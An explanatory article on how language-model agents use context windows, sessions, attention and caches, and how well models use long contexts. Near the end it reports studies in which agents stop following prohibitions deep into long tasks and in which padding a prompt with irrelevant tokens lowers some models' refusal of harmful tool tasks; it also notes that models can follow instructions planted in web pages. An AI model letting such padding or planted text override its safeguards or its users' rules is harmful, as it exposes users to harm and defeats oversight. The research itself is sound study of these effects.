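# Context windows and sessions in language-model agents

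## How a language-model agent works, one model call at a time

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task, such as fixing a bug or gathering figures from a dozen websites, by calling a large language model many times and acting on what the model writes. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two agents that write software. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at each call. A session is the stored activity that a user thinks of as one piece of work with the agent, and it can include hundreds of calls and far more text than one context window holds. How a session relates to the context window depends on what happens during each call and what remains afterward.

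### Tokens and model calls

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a word. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the ", which becomes six integers: 3086, 9059, 10139, 402, 290 and 220.

A model call is one request to the model. The caller sends a sequence of tokens, and the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. The context of the call is the whole sequence, including the tokens the caller sent and those the model has generated so far. Both kinds of token count towards the context window (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

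A model turns a context into probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixed before anyone used the model. An ordinary call doesn't change the weights. If θ is the weights, c the tokens sent and y the reply, the call draws y from a distribution p(y | c, θ). The only other inputs are settings, such as how much randomness to allow. A second call therefore has no information from the first unless the caller includes it in the new c.

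Engineers call this property statelessness. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Willison writes that models start every prompt "from the same blank slate". A chat program therefore sends the whole conversation again with each request. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a request containing only the greeting "Hello, Claude" takes 12 input tokens. The next request takes 30, because it repeats the greeting and adds the model's "Hello!" and a new question.

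Callers can also invent the history. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, although they must return reasoning and tool-request blocks unchanged while a tool is in use. The weights hold no record of past replies, so during each call the model has only the supplied history to work from and no original to compare it with.

Some services store the conversation on the provider's servers instead of the caller's machine, but the model still has to receive the earlier text. With Anthropic's test feature, message threads, the caller sends only the new messages, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI lets a caller refer to an earlier response by an identifier, but bills all the earlier input tokens in such a chain as input again.

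Providers also use prompt caching, which means they keep some of the intermediate calculations from recent calls. Reusing these saves computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an old one. The cache adds no information beyond what is already in the new prompt, so there is little reason to call it memory.

### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds each context, runs the tools and stores the history. A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness describes each tool in the context, and the model can then write a request to use one.

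The loop goes like this:

1. The harness builds a context from its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and calls the model.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool, with the tool's name and arguments.
3. If the reply is a request, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the request and the result to the earlier context and calls the model again.
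5. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

The harness can also block a tool call at step 3. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a developer can block a tool or require approval for it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that if a call is rejected, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. For a few tools, including web search, the provider's servers run the operation and may repeat the loop several times before replying to the developer's program, but the model's role is the same.

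Even the first context contains text that the user didn't type. When Codex makes a request, OpenAI's server supplies a system message, and Codex sends the tool definitions and a block of instructions. Codex then adds a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the developer or user, and the current working folder. The user's request comes last. Bolin reports that if the working folder changes partway through, Codex appends a new message about it and leaves the old one in place, so the beginning of the prompt stays identical and the cache can still be used. The context can therefore contain two statements about the working folder, with only the later one correct.

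Counting model calls is clearer than counting turns, because vendors define "turn" differently. In Codex, a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's answer and may include hundreds of tool calls, whereas in Anthropic's kit it is one request and its result.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the function `mean` in `stats.py` return nothing for an empty list, and then to run the tests. The table lists what the model receives in each of the first three calls. The sizes are illustrative, except for 286 of the 1,000 tokens in the top row. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives that figure as the size of the hidden prompt that its service adds for Claude Opus 5.5 whenever a request includes tools.

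| Item, in order | Comes from | Tokens | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool definitions | Harness and provider | 1,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| The user's request | User | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Request to read `stats.py` | Model, in call 1 | 30 | | yes | yes |
| Text of `stats.py` | Harness, from disk | 400 | | yes | yes |
| Request to change one function | Model, in call 2 | 120 | | | yes |
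| Notice that the edit succeeded | Harness | 10 | | | yes |
| **Input tokens in the call** | | | **1,020** | **1,450** | **1,580** |

In call 1, the model doesn't have the text of the file, so it can do little except ask to read it. In call 2, the context includes the file, and the model replies with an edit. In call 3, the context also includes the edit and a message that it succeeded, and the model replies with a 40-token request to run the tests. Each context after the first is the previous context followed by the model's reply (y) and the tool result (r): c₂ = c₁ + y₁ + r₁ and c₃ = c₂ + y₂ + r₂.

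The harness now runs the tests, which pass and produce 80 tokens of output. The harness has this output, but it is not yet in any context, so if the harness crashed now, no model call would include the result. The harness then includes the output in a fourth call, of 1,700 tokens, and the model writes a 30-token message telling the user that the work is done. The loop ends because that message contains no tool request.

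The four calls together took in 5,750 tokens and produced 220. The gap widens quickly as the task gets longer. If the first context has *a* tokens and every cycle adds *d*, then *n* calls send a total of *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. A hundred calls that start at 1,020 tokens and grow by 500 each time send about 2.6 million, though the last context contains only about 50,000. Bolin concedes that the amount of data Codex sends grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI accepts this partly because stateless requests suit customers who do not allow it to retain their data, and because caching keeps the computation needed to run the model, which outweighs the work of sending the data, roughly proportional to length. Caching does not shorten the context, which keeps growing towards the limit of the window.

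### Where information can sit

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, formalizes the loop. At step *t*, the agent takes an observation *o* from its environment and retrieves an item *m* from its memory, and the model draws an action from π(· | *o*, *m*), where π is the model with its fixed weights. Because the model conditions only on *o* and *m*, the environment and the memory store can affect the action only through what the agent observed or retrieved. Xu's "memory" covers both the working context and longer-term storage, but these behave so differently that it is better to separate them. Information can then sit in four places: the weights, the current context, the harness's event log and the outside world.

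The weights hold what the model learned in training, including general knowledge and habits of work. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, so that the models call those tools more reliably than custom equivalents. Everything in the weights is available in every call without anyone sending it, but the weights contain nothing about this morning's version of `stats.py`.

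The current context holds the details of the task and exists for one call. Anything in it can influence the reply, but that doesn't mean the model will use a long context well.

The event log is the stored record of messages, tool requests and results in a session, whether or not the model still receives them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that keeps the log outside the harness and only ever adds entries to it. When a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log by the session's identifier and resumes from the last event. The interruption makes no difference to the model, because each call starts from a fresh text anyway. After reading events from the log, the harness can also reorder them, trim them or replace them with a summary (compaction) before adding them to the context, so Anthropic warns against treating the session as the context window.

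A log can also contain text that its owner cannot read. Codex stores some of the model's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request. Only OpenAI's server can decrypt this reasoning, so the log's owner can read less than the model received.

The outside world is everything else, such as files, databases and web services. If a colleague changes `stats.py` between the second and third calls of the example, the disk has the new text but the context and the log still have the old text. The third call will contain no sign of the change unless the harness checks for it. An agent can even use a password that never enters its context. In Anthropic's hosted service, a separate program fetches the credentials for an outside service and calls that service on the agent's behalf.

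Information from the log or the outside world reaches the model in one of two ways. The model can request it, as with `stats.py`, and the harness appends the result. Anthropic's hosted service supports the same method for the log, with an operation that fetches a chosen range of past events. The harness can also add information that the model didn't request. Claude Code does this with CLAUDE.md, a project file of standing instructions, by including its text in every request to the model. Instructions in a file that is never loaded have no effect on the reply.

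### One agent, many texts

An agent can start a subagent, which is another agent with its own context. In Claude Code, the subagent starts with its own instructions and the project file, but none of the parent's conversation history. When it finishes, only its final response goes back to the parent, as a tool result. A subagent might read thirty files to answer one question and add only a paragraph to the parent's context. If that paragraph leaves out something the subagent did, the parent's context contains no other record of it.

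To the user, a single agent accepted a request, looked at a file, changed it, tested the change, and still remembered the request at the end. The model received four separate texts and continued each of them, and the harness provided the continuity by copying the old text into the new one every time. As long as the harness copies everything, the user's description matches the model's inputs closely enough that the difference seldom matters. The two no longer match once the history is too long to copy, the harness shortens it, or work passes to a subagent or a new session. A user's instruction may then be in the log but missing from the context in which the model chose to act, so whether "the agent" had been told depends on which text one examines.

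## What a context window is and why it is limited

The context window, *W*, is the most tokens the model can take into account in one call. It has to hold both the *x* input tokens and the *y* tokens the model generates, so *x* + *y* ≤ *W*. The harness can copy the whole history into every call only while that history fits in the window. Anthropic's *Context windows* also uses the term for the text itself, as many people do, which can cause confusion. A model with a million-token window may be working from a context of 3,000 tokens, and the unused room then has no effect on its reply.

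### What counts towards the limit

Everything in the request counts toward the context window, including system instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages, tool results, images and documents. In an example from Anthropic, a request with only a simple weather tool and a one-line question comes to 403 input tokens.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also count toward the window. Anthropic's service keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default for its recent models, including every Opus from 4.5 onwards, but removes reasoning from earlier turns for older models. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning in each of fifty turns, keeping it all takes 200,000 tokens, which is the entire window of an older Claude model.

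Anthropic's service rejects a request if the input alone is longer than the window. If the input fits, recent models begin their reply and stop if they reach the limit. The service then returns a code giving the reason. An agent that sends 990,000 tokens to a million-token model therefore has 10,000 left for its reasoning and answer together, even if the developer asked for up to 128,000. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count of the tokens they have left. For the other Claude models, the harness has to keep count.

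### A budget for a million tokens

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. These two limits add up to the full window, so a developer can plan the input separately from the output. The table shows such a plan for a coding agent. The first row is OpenAI's limit, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Item | Tokens | Input room left |
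|---|---|---|
| Maximum input | | 922,000 |
| Instructions from the provider and developer | 8,000 | 914,000 |
| Definitions of 40 tools, at 400 each | 16,000 | 898,000 |
| Project file and the user's request | 6,000 | 892,000 |

The remaining 892,000 tokens are for history. Suppose each cycle of the agent loop adds 700 tokens of reasoning, a 300-token tool request and a 3,000-token result. The agent can then complete 223 cycles before the input is full. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so the history could hold more than half a million words. A single command can still fill it if the command prints a very large file. At Google's rate of four characters to a token, a log file of five million characters is about 1.25 million tokens, which is more than the whole window.

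Most harnesses step in before that point. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that harnesses usually start to summarize at around 90–95% of the window. With GPT-6 Astra, the harness has to apply that percentage to the maximum input, not the full window. Ninety percent of the full window is 945,000 tokens, which is more than the next call can accept. Ninety percent of the maximum input is 829,800 tokens, which leaves room for 199 cycles in this example.

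The price rises earlier still, once a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens. OpenAI then charges twice the normal input rate and one and a half times the normal output rate for the entire request. Without caching, 272,000 input tokens cost $2.72 and 273,000 cost $5.46. The agent in the table passes that point in its 61st cycle, with more than two thirds of its input room unused.

### Window sizes in late 2026

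Several leading developers now offer context windows of about a million tokens. The table draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, a news report that cites Google's model card.

| Model | Context window | Longest output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Anthropic |
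| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | 64,000 in a standard response | NDTV Profit |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | Google DeepMind |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same limits as GPT-6 Astra according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a business directory entry and so a weaker source. Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, also has a million-token window, according to a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). Smaller windows remain common among models that people can run on their own machines. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for one such model, lists a window of up to 256,000 tokens.

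What a million-token limit counts varies by model. For Gemini 4 Neon, it covers input and output combined. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists separate limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens for the Gemini 3.x models. Anyone comparing models for a long-running agent needs to know the input limit, the output limit and whether the two share a total.

### Why longer contexts cost more

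Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and an operation called attention moves information between these vectors. The layer computes three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token up to and including *i*, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

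output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ*≤*ᵢ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*, where *aᵢⱼ* = softmax*ⱼ*(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, *d* is the number of entries in each query or key, and softmax turns scores into weights.

The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and the *n*th needs *n*, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A thousand tokens need 500,500 comparisons and a million tokens need about 500 billion, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. The model repeats this process in every layer, and each layer does it many times in parallel units called heads. Software can avoid storing the full table of scores, but ordinary attention still has to compute them.

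This growth hardly matters for short texts, because attention is then a small part of the computation. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 64 query heads and a head dimension of 128. Each weight requires about two arithmetic operations per token, or 140 billion in all, however long the context is. Attention for a token with *n* tokens of context requires about 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 × *n* operations, or 2.6 million × *n*. The two amounts are equal at around 53,000 tokens of context. At a million tokens, attention would require about 19 times as many operations as everything else.

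Once the model has processed the input, it doesn't have to repeat all those comparisons for every new token. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Each new token then needs only *n* comparisons in each head. The saving in computation costs memory:

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

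The 2 at the front accounts for storing both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B has 8 key-value heads, each of which serves 8 query heads. With 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. At 131,072 tokens, the model's full window, the cache takes 40 GiB. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 320 GiB.

Each conversation with different text needs its own cache, so a server that handles many users at once can run out of memory long before it runs out of computing power. A large cache also slows generation, because the processor has to read all of it to produce each token. At 3 terabytes per second, reading 40 GiB takes about 14 milliseconds. With a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, the same design would need a 320 GiB cache for one conversation, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

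Representing position is a separate problem. In the attention formula above, swapping two earlier tokens, along with their keys and values, leaves the output unchanged, so the model needs another way to represent order. The most common method, rotary position encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, which makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens. If the longest training text had 100,000 tokens, training never adjusted the weights for tokens 500,000 apart. Developers can rescale the angles and train the model further on longer texts, but the computation needed for attention then grows quadratically with text length during training too. They also need texts in which something near the beginning is relevant to something near the end, and few natural documents of a million tokens meet that requirement.

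None of this sets the limit at a particular number of tokens, because computation and memory rise smoothly with length, and reliability beyond the trained length falls off at a rate that varies by model. The developer chooses a limit that it has trained for and is willing to serve, and the service enforces it. Developers also make different choices about pricing. OpenAI's surcharge begins at 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges its standard price throughout the million-token window for every model that has one except Haiku 5.5, which costs more above 100,000. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes cost as the other main constraint, alongside models' earlier inability to process so many tokens, and recommends caching to reduce it. Lower cost is also a selling point. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, covers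 a December launch by a company whose name refers to computation that grows more slowly than the square of the input length.

### What the window is not

The weights take up the same space whether the context has ten tokens or a million. A larger model can have a smaller window. Enlarging the window lets the caller supply more input but doesn't give the model new knowledge.

The key-value cache is closer to the window because it grows with the context, but it holds values computed from the text. A server can delete it and recompute it from the same tokens. Engineers can also shrink it without changing the number of tokens the model accepts, for example by storing each number in one byte instead of two. Salle and colleagues distinguish cache compression from compaction on similar grounds. Cache compression methods select which earlier tokens to keep, whereas in compaction a model writes a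 new, shorter text.

Retrieval adds a store of text outside the model. Suppose a company keeps ten million tokens of manuals in a searchable database. If the harness fetches the five passages that best match a question, at 800 tokens each, the context grows by 4,000 tokens. Enlarging the database doesn't help if the search misses the right passage.

The harness may also set a cut-off far below the model's limit. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which was 16–38% of the window for the models with million-token windows and 40–95% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window. An agent built on a million-token model may therefore never work from more than 160,000 tokens at a time. According to Anthropic, chat interfaces such as claude.ai can also drop the oldest text first as new text comes in. The window size on a model's specification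 page is thus an upper bound on what a given product sends to the model.

### Working memory and main memory

Anthropic compares the context window to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing something, such as the digits of a sum in progress. The comparison is good in that both hold information the current step can use directly, while anything else has to come from somewhere slower. A model that has never received a file can't reason about its contents, much as a person can't add up figures they haven't seen.

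Comparing a context window to human working memory can mislead, partly because their capacities differ so much. Psychologists usually put human working memory at a handful of items, while a million-token context can hold several novels word for word. People also forget those items with distraction and time, whereas a token stays in the context exactly as written until the harness removes it entirely. A person who works on something for an hour usually learns from it, but the model's weights stay the same.

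*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) uses the term "working memory" more carefully, for a data structure that persists across model calls. It holds current goals, recent observations and whatever the agent has retrieved. On this account, working memory belongs to the harness, which builds the context for each call from part of it. This fits the agent loop better than the everyday comparison does, because it explains how a goal can persist between model calls.

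In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace the vocabulary to Soar and ACT-R, computer models of human cognition that predate language models. These systems kept facts apart from rules for acting and had explicit operations for using each. They argue that language-model agents adopted the terms without the boundaries those systems assumed. A context holds instructions, facts and tool results in one sequence of tokens, and only their wording and a few markers indicate which is which.

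Engineers often compare the context window to a computer's main memory. A processor can work only on data in main memory, which is much smaller than the disk, so the operating system moves data between the two as needed. Some agent designs borrow this idea and move text in and out of the context. The comparison works well for deciding what to load and what to leave on disk.

The comparison with main memory works badly for what happens once text is in the context. A program reads memory by address and gets back exactly what it stored, whatever else is in memory. In a transformer, every new token draws on the whole context through attention, so an irrelevant document adds computation and can change the answer. A program can also overwrite a single byte in place, but if a harness changes one token near the beginning of a context, the keys and values of all the later tokens may change, and the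 server has to recompute them. An operating system can mark a region of memory as data that the processor must never execute, but no comparable mechanism stops a model from following a sentence in a web page as if the user had written it. Developers train models to resist this, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Sliding windows and fixed-size states

Some models use sliding-window attention in most layers to reduce the computation and memory needed for long contexts. In these layers, the model compares each token with at most the last *w* tokens. *Primers • Gemma 4* states that this reduces the number of comparisons for *n* tokens from the order of *n*² to the order of *n* × *w*. The cache for each of these layers stops growing at *w* tokens.

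The sliding window *w* applies to a single layer, unlike the context window, which applies to the whole model. Google's open Gemma 4 models combine sliding-window layers with global layers, in which each token can attend to all earlier tokens in the context. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, most of these models have five sliding-window layers for every global layer. The global layers let a token near the end draw directly on one near the beginning, so the 256,000-token limit has its usual meaning. If the 80-layer model in the earlier calculation used roughly this ratio with *w* = 1,024, its cache at 131,072 tokens would shrink from 40 GiB to just under 7 GiB. Nearly all of that would belong to the global layers, whose cache would keep growing with the length of the context.

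In a model with only sliding-window layers, information can travel further than *w*, because a token can take in information from a token 1,000 positions back, whose vector already contains information from 1,000 positions before that. With 80 layers and *w* = 1,024, the furthest possible reach is 80 × 1,023, or 81,840 tokens. The model can process a text of any length, since the cache stays the same size, but a token further back than that can't affect the next token. Such a model therefore has a context window in the sense defined here, set by its architecture. This window is much larger than *w* and may be much smaller than the input.

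Recurrent models, such as Mamba (2023), replace the growing cache with a state *s* of fixed size. The model updates the state with each token, *sₜ* = *f*(*sₜ*₋₁, *xₜ*), and then discards the token. The work per token is constant, and the design sets no maximum input length, although a developer may still impose one. A trace of the first token could in principle last forever, so no token is ever strictly out of range.

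The size of the state limits how much information the model can retain. Suppose the state takes 16 MiB, or about 134 million bits, and the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so identifying a token takes 17 bits. There are then more possible texts of eight million tokens than possible states, so at least two of those texts must leave the model in the same state. From then on, the model gives identical probabilities whichever of the two it has read. Real models lose detail far sooner because training doesn't teach them to pack text nearly that tightly. In the 80-layer transformer, 16 MiB would hold the keys and values of only 51 tokens.

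Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with a few attention layers. If 10 of the 80 layers used attention, the cache would need 40 KiB per token, or 5 GiB at 131,072 tokens. Those ten layers would still need a length limit for the reasons above.

A model's architecture affects what one can infer from a log of an agent's inputs. In a transformer with global attention, the keys and values of an instruction remain available for as long as the instruction is in the context, whether or not the model follows it. In a recurrent model, later text can gradually overwrite the instruction, with no cut-off and no summary. The log could then show that the harness sent the instruction and never removed it, even though none of it remained in the state the model acted from.

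## How well models use a long context

In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a user asks Claude Sonnet 4 how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the day the user planted tomato saplings. The chat history in the model's context contains both dates, and the answer is six days. But the model replies that it can't tell because the history doesn't give the dates.

Anyone with a record of the call can check whether the harness put a passage in the context. It is harder to tell whether the model used the passage, because the only evidence is the reply. Researchers therefore plant information in the context, vary the amount of text around it, and score whether the reply uses the information correctly.

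### Effective context length

The effective context length is the length up to which a model still performs a stated task to a stated standard. If S(*n*) is the model's score with *n* tokens of context and *p* is the pass mark, then:

effective length = the largest *n* for which S(*m*) ≥ *p* at every tested length *m* ≤ *n*

The choice of *p* makes a large difference. The table applies three pass marks to scores from *Oolong* (2025), a test in which the model must combine facts scattered through its input. K stands for roughly a thousand tokens, and 128K was the longest input in this part of the test.

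| Pass mark | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 32K | 16K | 8K | under 8K |
| 60 points | 128K | 64K | 16K | 16K |
| 60% of the model's own score at 8K | 128K | 64K | 32K | 128K |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.94 at 8K and 62.42 at 128K, so its effective length is 32K with a pass mark of 80 and 128K with a pass mark of 60. Setting the pass mark relative to each model's starting score can change how the models rank. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 74.43 and still scored 48.02 at 128K, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88.13 to 25.06.

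*100-LongBench* (2025) proposes a relative measure, (S(*n*) − *B*) / *B*, where S(*n*) is the model's score at input length *n* and *B* is its average score on inputs of about 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. This isolates the effect of length. Someone choosing a model also needs the absolute score, because a model that does equally badly at every length shows no decline on the relative measure.

Effective length also depends on the task. With a pass mark of 60, GPT-5 has an effective length of 64K on the task in the table. On a second version of *Oolong*, built from real text, it scored 58.74, below the pass mark, even at the shortest length tested, 55K.

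### What different tests can show

The simplest test hides one sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text (the "haystack"). The needle might give a "special magic number" of 12345, and a question at the end asks for that number. The test is easy to run at any length, with the needle at any depth. But because the question repeats the needle's wording, a model can succeed just by matching words. A failure is therefore more informative than a perfect score, which is only weak evidence that the model can do harder tasks.

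Other tests remove the wording that the question and the needle share. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example from one of them, NoLiMa, in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Agents often face this kind of gap, for example when a rule about customer records applies to a file called `export_q3.csv`. If the model answers wrongly, it may have missed the needle, or it may not know where the opera house is. Chroma reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge. A correct answer can also be a guess, so *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends the test to a million characters, requires the model to cite the sentences that support its answer.

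Some tests require the model to combine facts from many places. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) give a variable X1 a value, scatter lines such as X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the input, and ask the model for every variable with that value. Tests like this identify models that can find one fact but lose track of several. In many of them, a longer input also contains more facts to combine, so a lower score may be due to the extra facts as well as the length.

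Multi-step agent tests give the model tools and score what it does over many calls. They are the closest to real use, but the cause of a failure is harder to trace because the agent may have overlooked an instruction, made a bad plan, misused a tool or refused the task. Experimenters also tend to lengthen the context with filler, which may affect a model differently from a long history of its own work.

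### Early results

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the document was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right document and 56.1% when given none. With 20 or 30 documents, it scored lower than it did with none when the right document was in the worst positions.

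Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with claimed context windows of at least 32K tokens on 13 tasks. The models were almost perfect at finding simple "needles", which are short pieces of information hidden in a long text. But only half of the models passed at 32K tokens when their scores were averaged over all the tasks. The pass mark was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 4K tokens.

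Later work showed that weakness in the middle is not a fixed property of language models. *HELMET* (2024) tested facts at different positions in inputs of up to 128K tokens. It found that models generally favored the most recent text and often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral 7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments anywhere in a long input. This greatly reduced the model's drop in performance in the middle, so position effects depend at least partly on training.

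### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Chroma tested 18 models, including the Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families. It kept each question and its needle (the passage containing the answer) the same and varied only the surrounding text. Scores fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the needle and question were less similar in meaning. Scores also fell when Chroma added a distractor, such as a professor's writing advice when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. Moving the needle among 11 positions made no notable difference. All the models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, but it could not explain why.

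Chroma then tested models on 306 questions about chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better when it received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens on average. The shorter prompts also left out distracting material, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published its code.

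*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test at a million tokens. It tested 26 models on eight abilities, seven of them at lengths from 8K to 1M tokens and the eighth on documents at their original length. For each of those seven, it averaged the scores over the range, giving more weight to the long inputs. The table shows the overall results for the three leading models.

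| Model | Overall score, 8K–128K | Overall score, 8K–1M |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.10 | 70.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.83 | 68.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.63 | 67.77 |

The overall score fell by an average of 24.3% across all 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest decline, at 8.5%. These figures understate the effect of length because the documents at their original length contribute equally to both columns. On the two groups of tasks that get longer, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 12–13%.

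The averages hide large differences between tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to pick out one of several similar requests in a long conversation, its average fell from 84.96 for lengths up to 128K to 49.67 for lengths up to 1M. These two averages imply a mean score of about 45 between 128K and 1M. On a task that required classifying a new example based on many labeled ones, it averaged 98.32 over the full range. One reason may be that a model can still classify correctly if it misses some of the examples, but has to find the one right request in the other task.

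Some models' scores fell sharply beyond 128K tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.4 at 128K to 54.4 at 256K, and GLM-4.7 from 30.1 to 7.0. These drops are hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, which could delete the sentence the model had to find. They note that such results combine real weakness with the effect of inputs that didn't fit.

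Several older weaknesses have shrunk. Most models now pass the simple needle test, and Huang and colleagues dropped *RULER*'s combination tasks because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. On *Oolong* at 128K tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ATLAS* predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may score higher than it reports. Position still matters on some tasks. When Chroma asked models to copy up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word among them, they placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning.

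### Rules that models stop following while they are still visible

Besides finding facts, an agent has to keep following constraints, which are instructions about what it must not do or how it must work. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested this with a simulated software outage. In the second turn, the agent read a file containing eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

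Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. The contexts reached only about 35,000 tokens and always contained the rules. Adding 20 tool definitions, or about 10,000 tokens, reduced compliance with the ban at turn 5 from 73% to 50%.

The paper's title overstates its results. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the twelve models. In those four, most of the decline came from the bullet-point rule, while compliance with the ban on first-person words stayed at 90% or above. Qwen 3.5 also often failed to end its responses with a fixed tag, as required. Gemma 4 31B broke the bullet-point rule only twice in 363 runs.

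The cause is also uncertain. Gamage attributes the decline to attention spread over more text, but the experiment didn't measure attention. The model's own earlier replies may also contribute, because once it has used bullet points, those replies are examples of breaking the rule, whereas each correct incident number is an example of following one. Gamage acknowledges this problem and notes that nobody has yet tested whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal API keys" declines in the same way. Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns, but didn't test this in any of the three experimental conditions.

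Models' refusal rates for harmful requests also change with context length. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tool-using tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding according to the abstract, but fell by half according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed less, and GPT-5's stayed high.

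Fewer refusals didn't necessarily lead to more completed harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so by then it could hardly complete anything. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks halved as its refusals increased, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals. Both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training is stored in the weights, so no harness can delete it from the context. Refusal rates still varied with the amount of irrelevant text, so a safety test with short prompts may not predict how an agent behaves late in a long task.

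### Whether larger windows are enough

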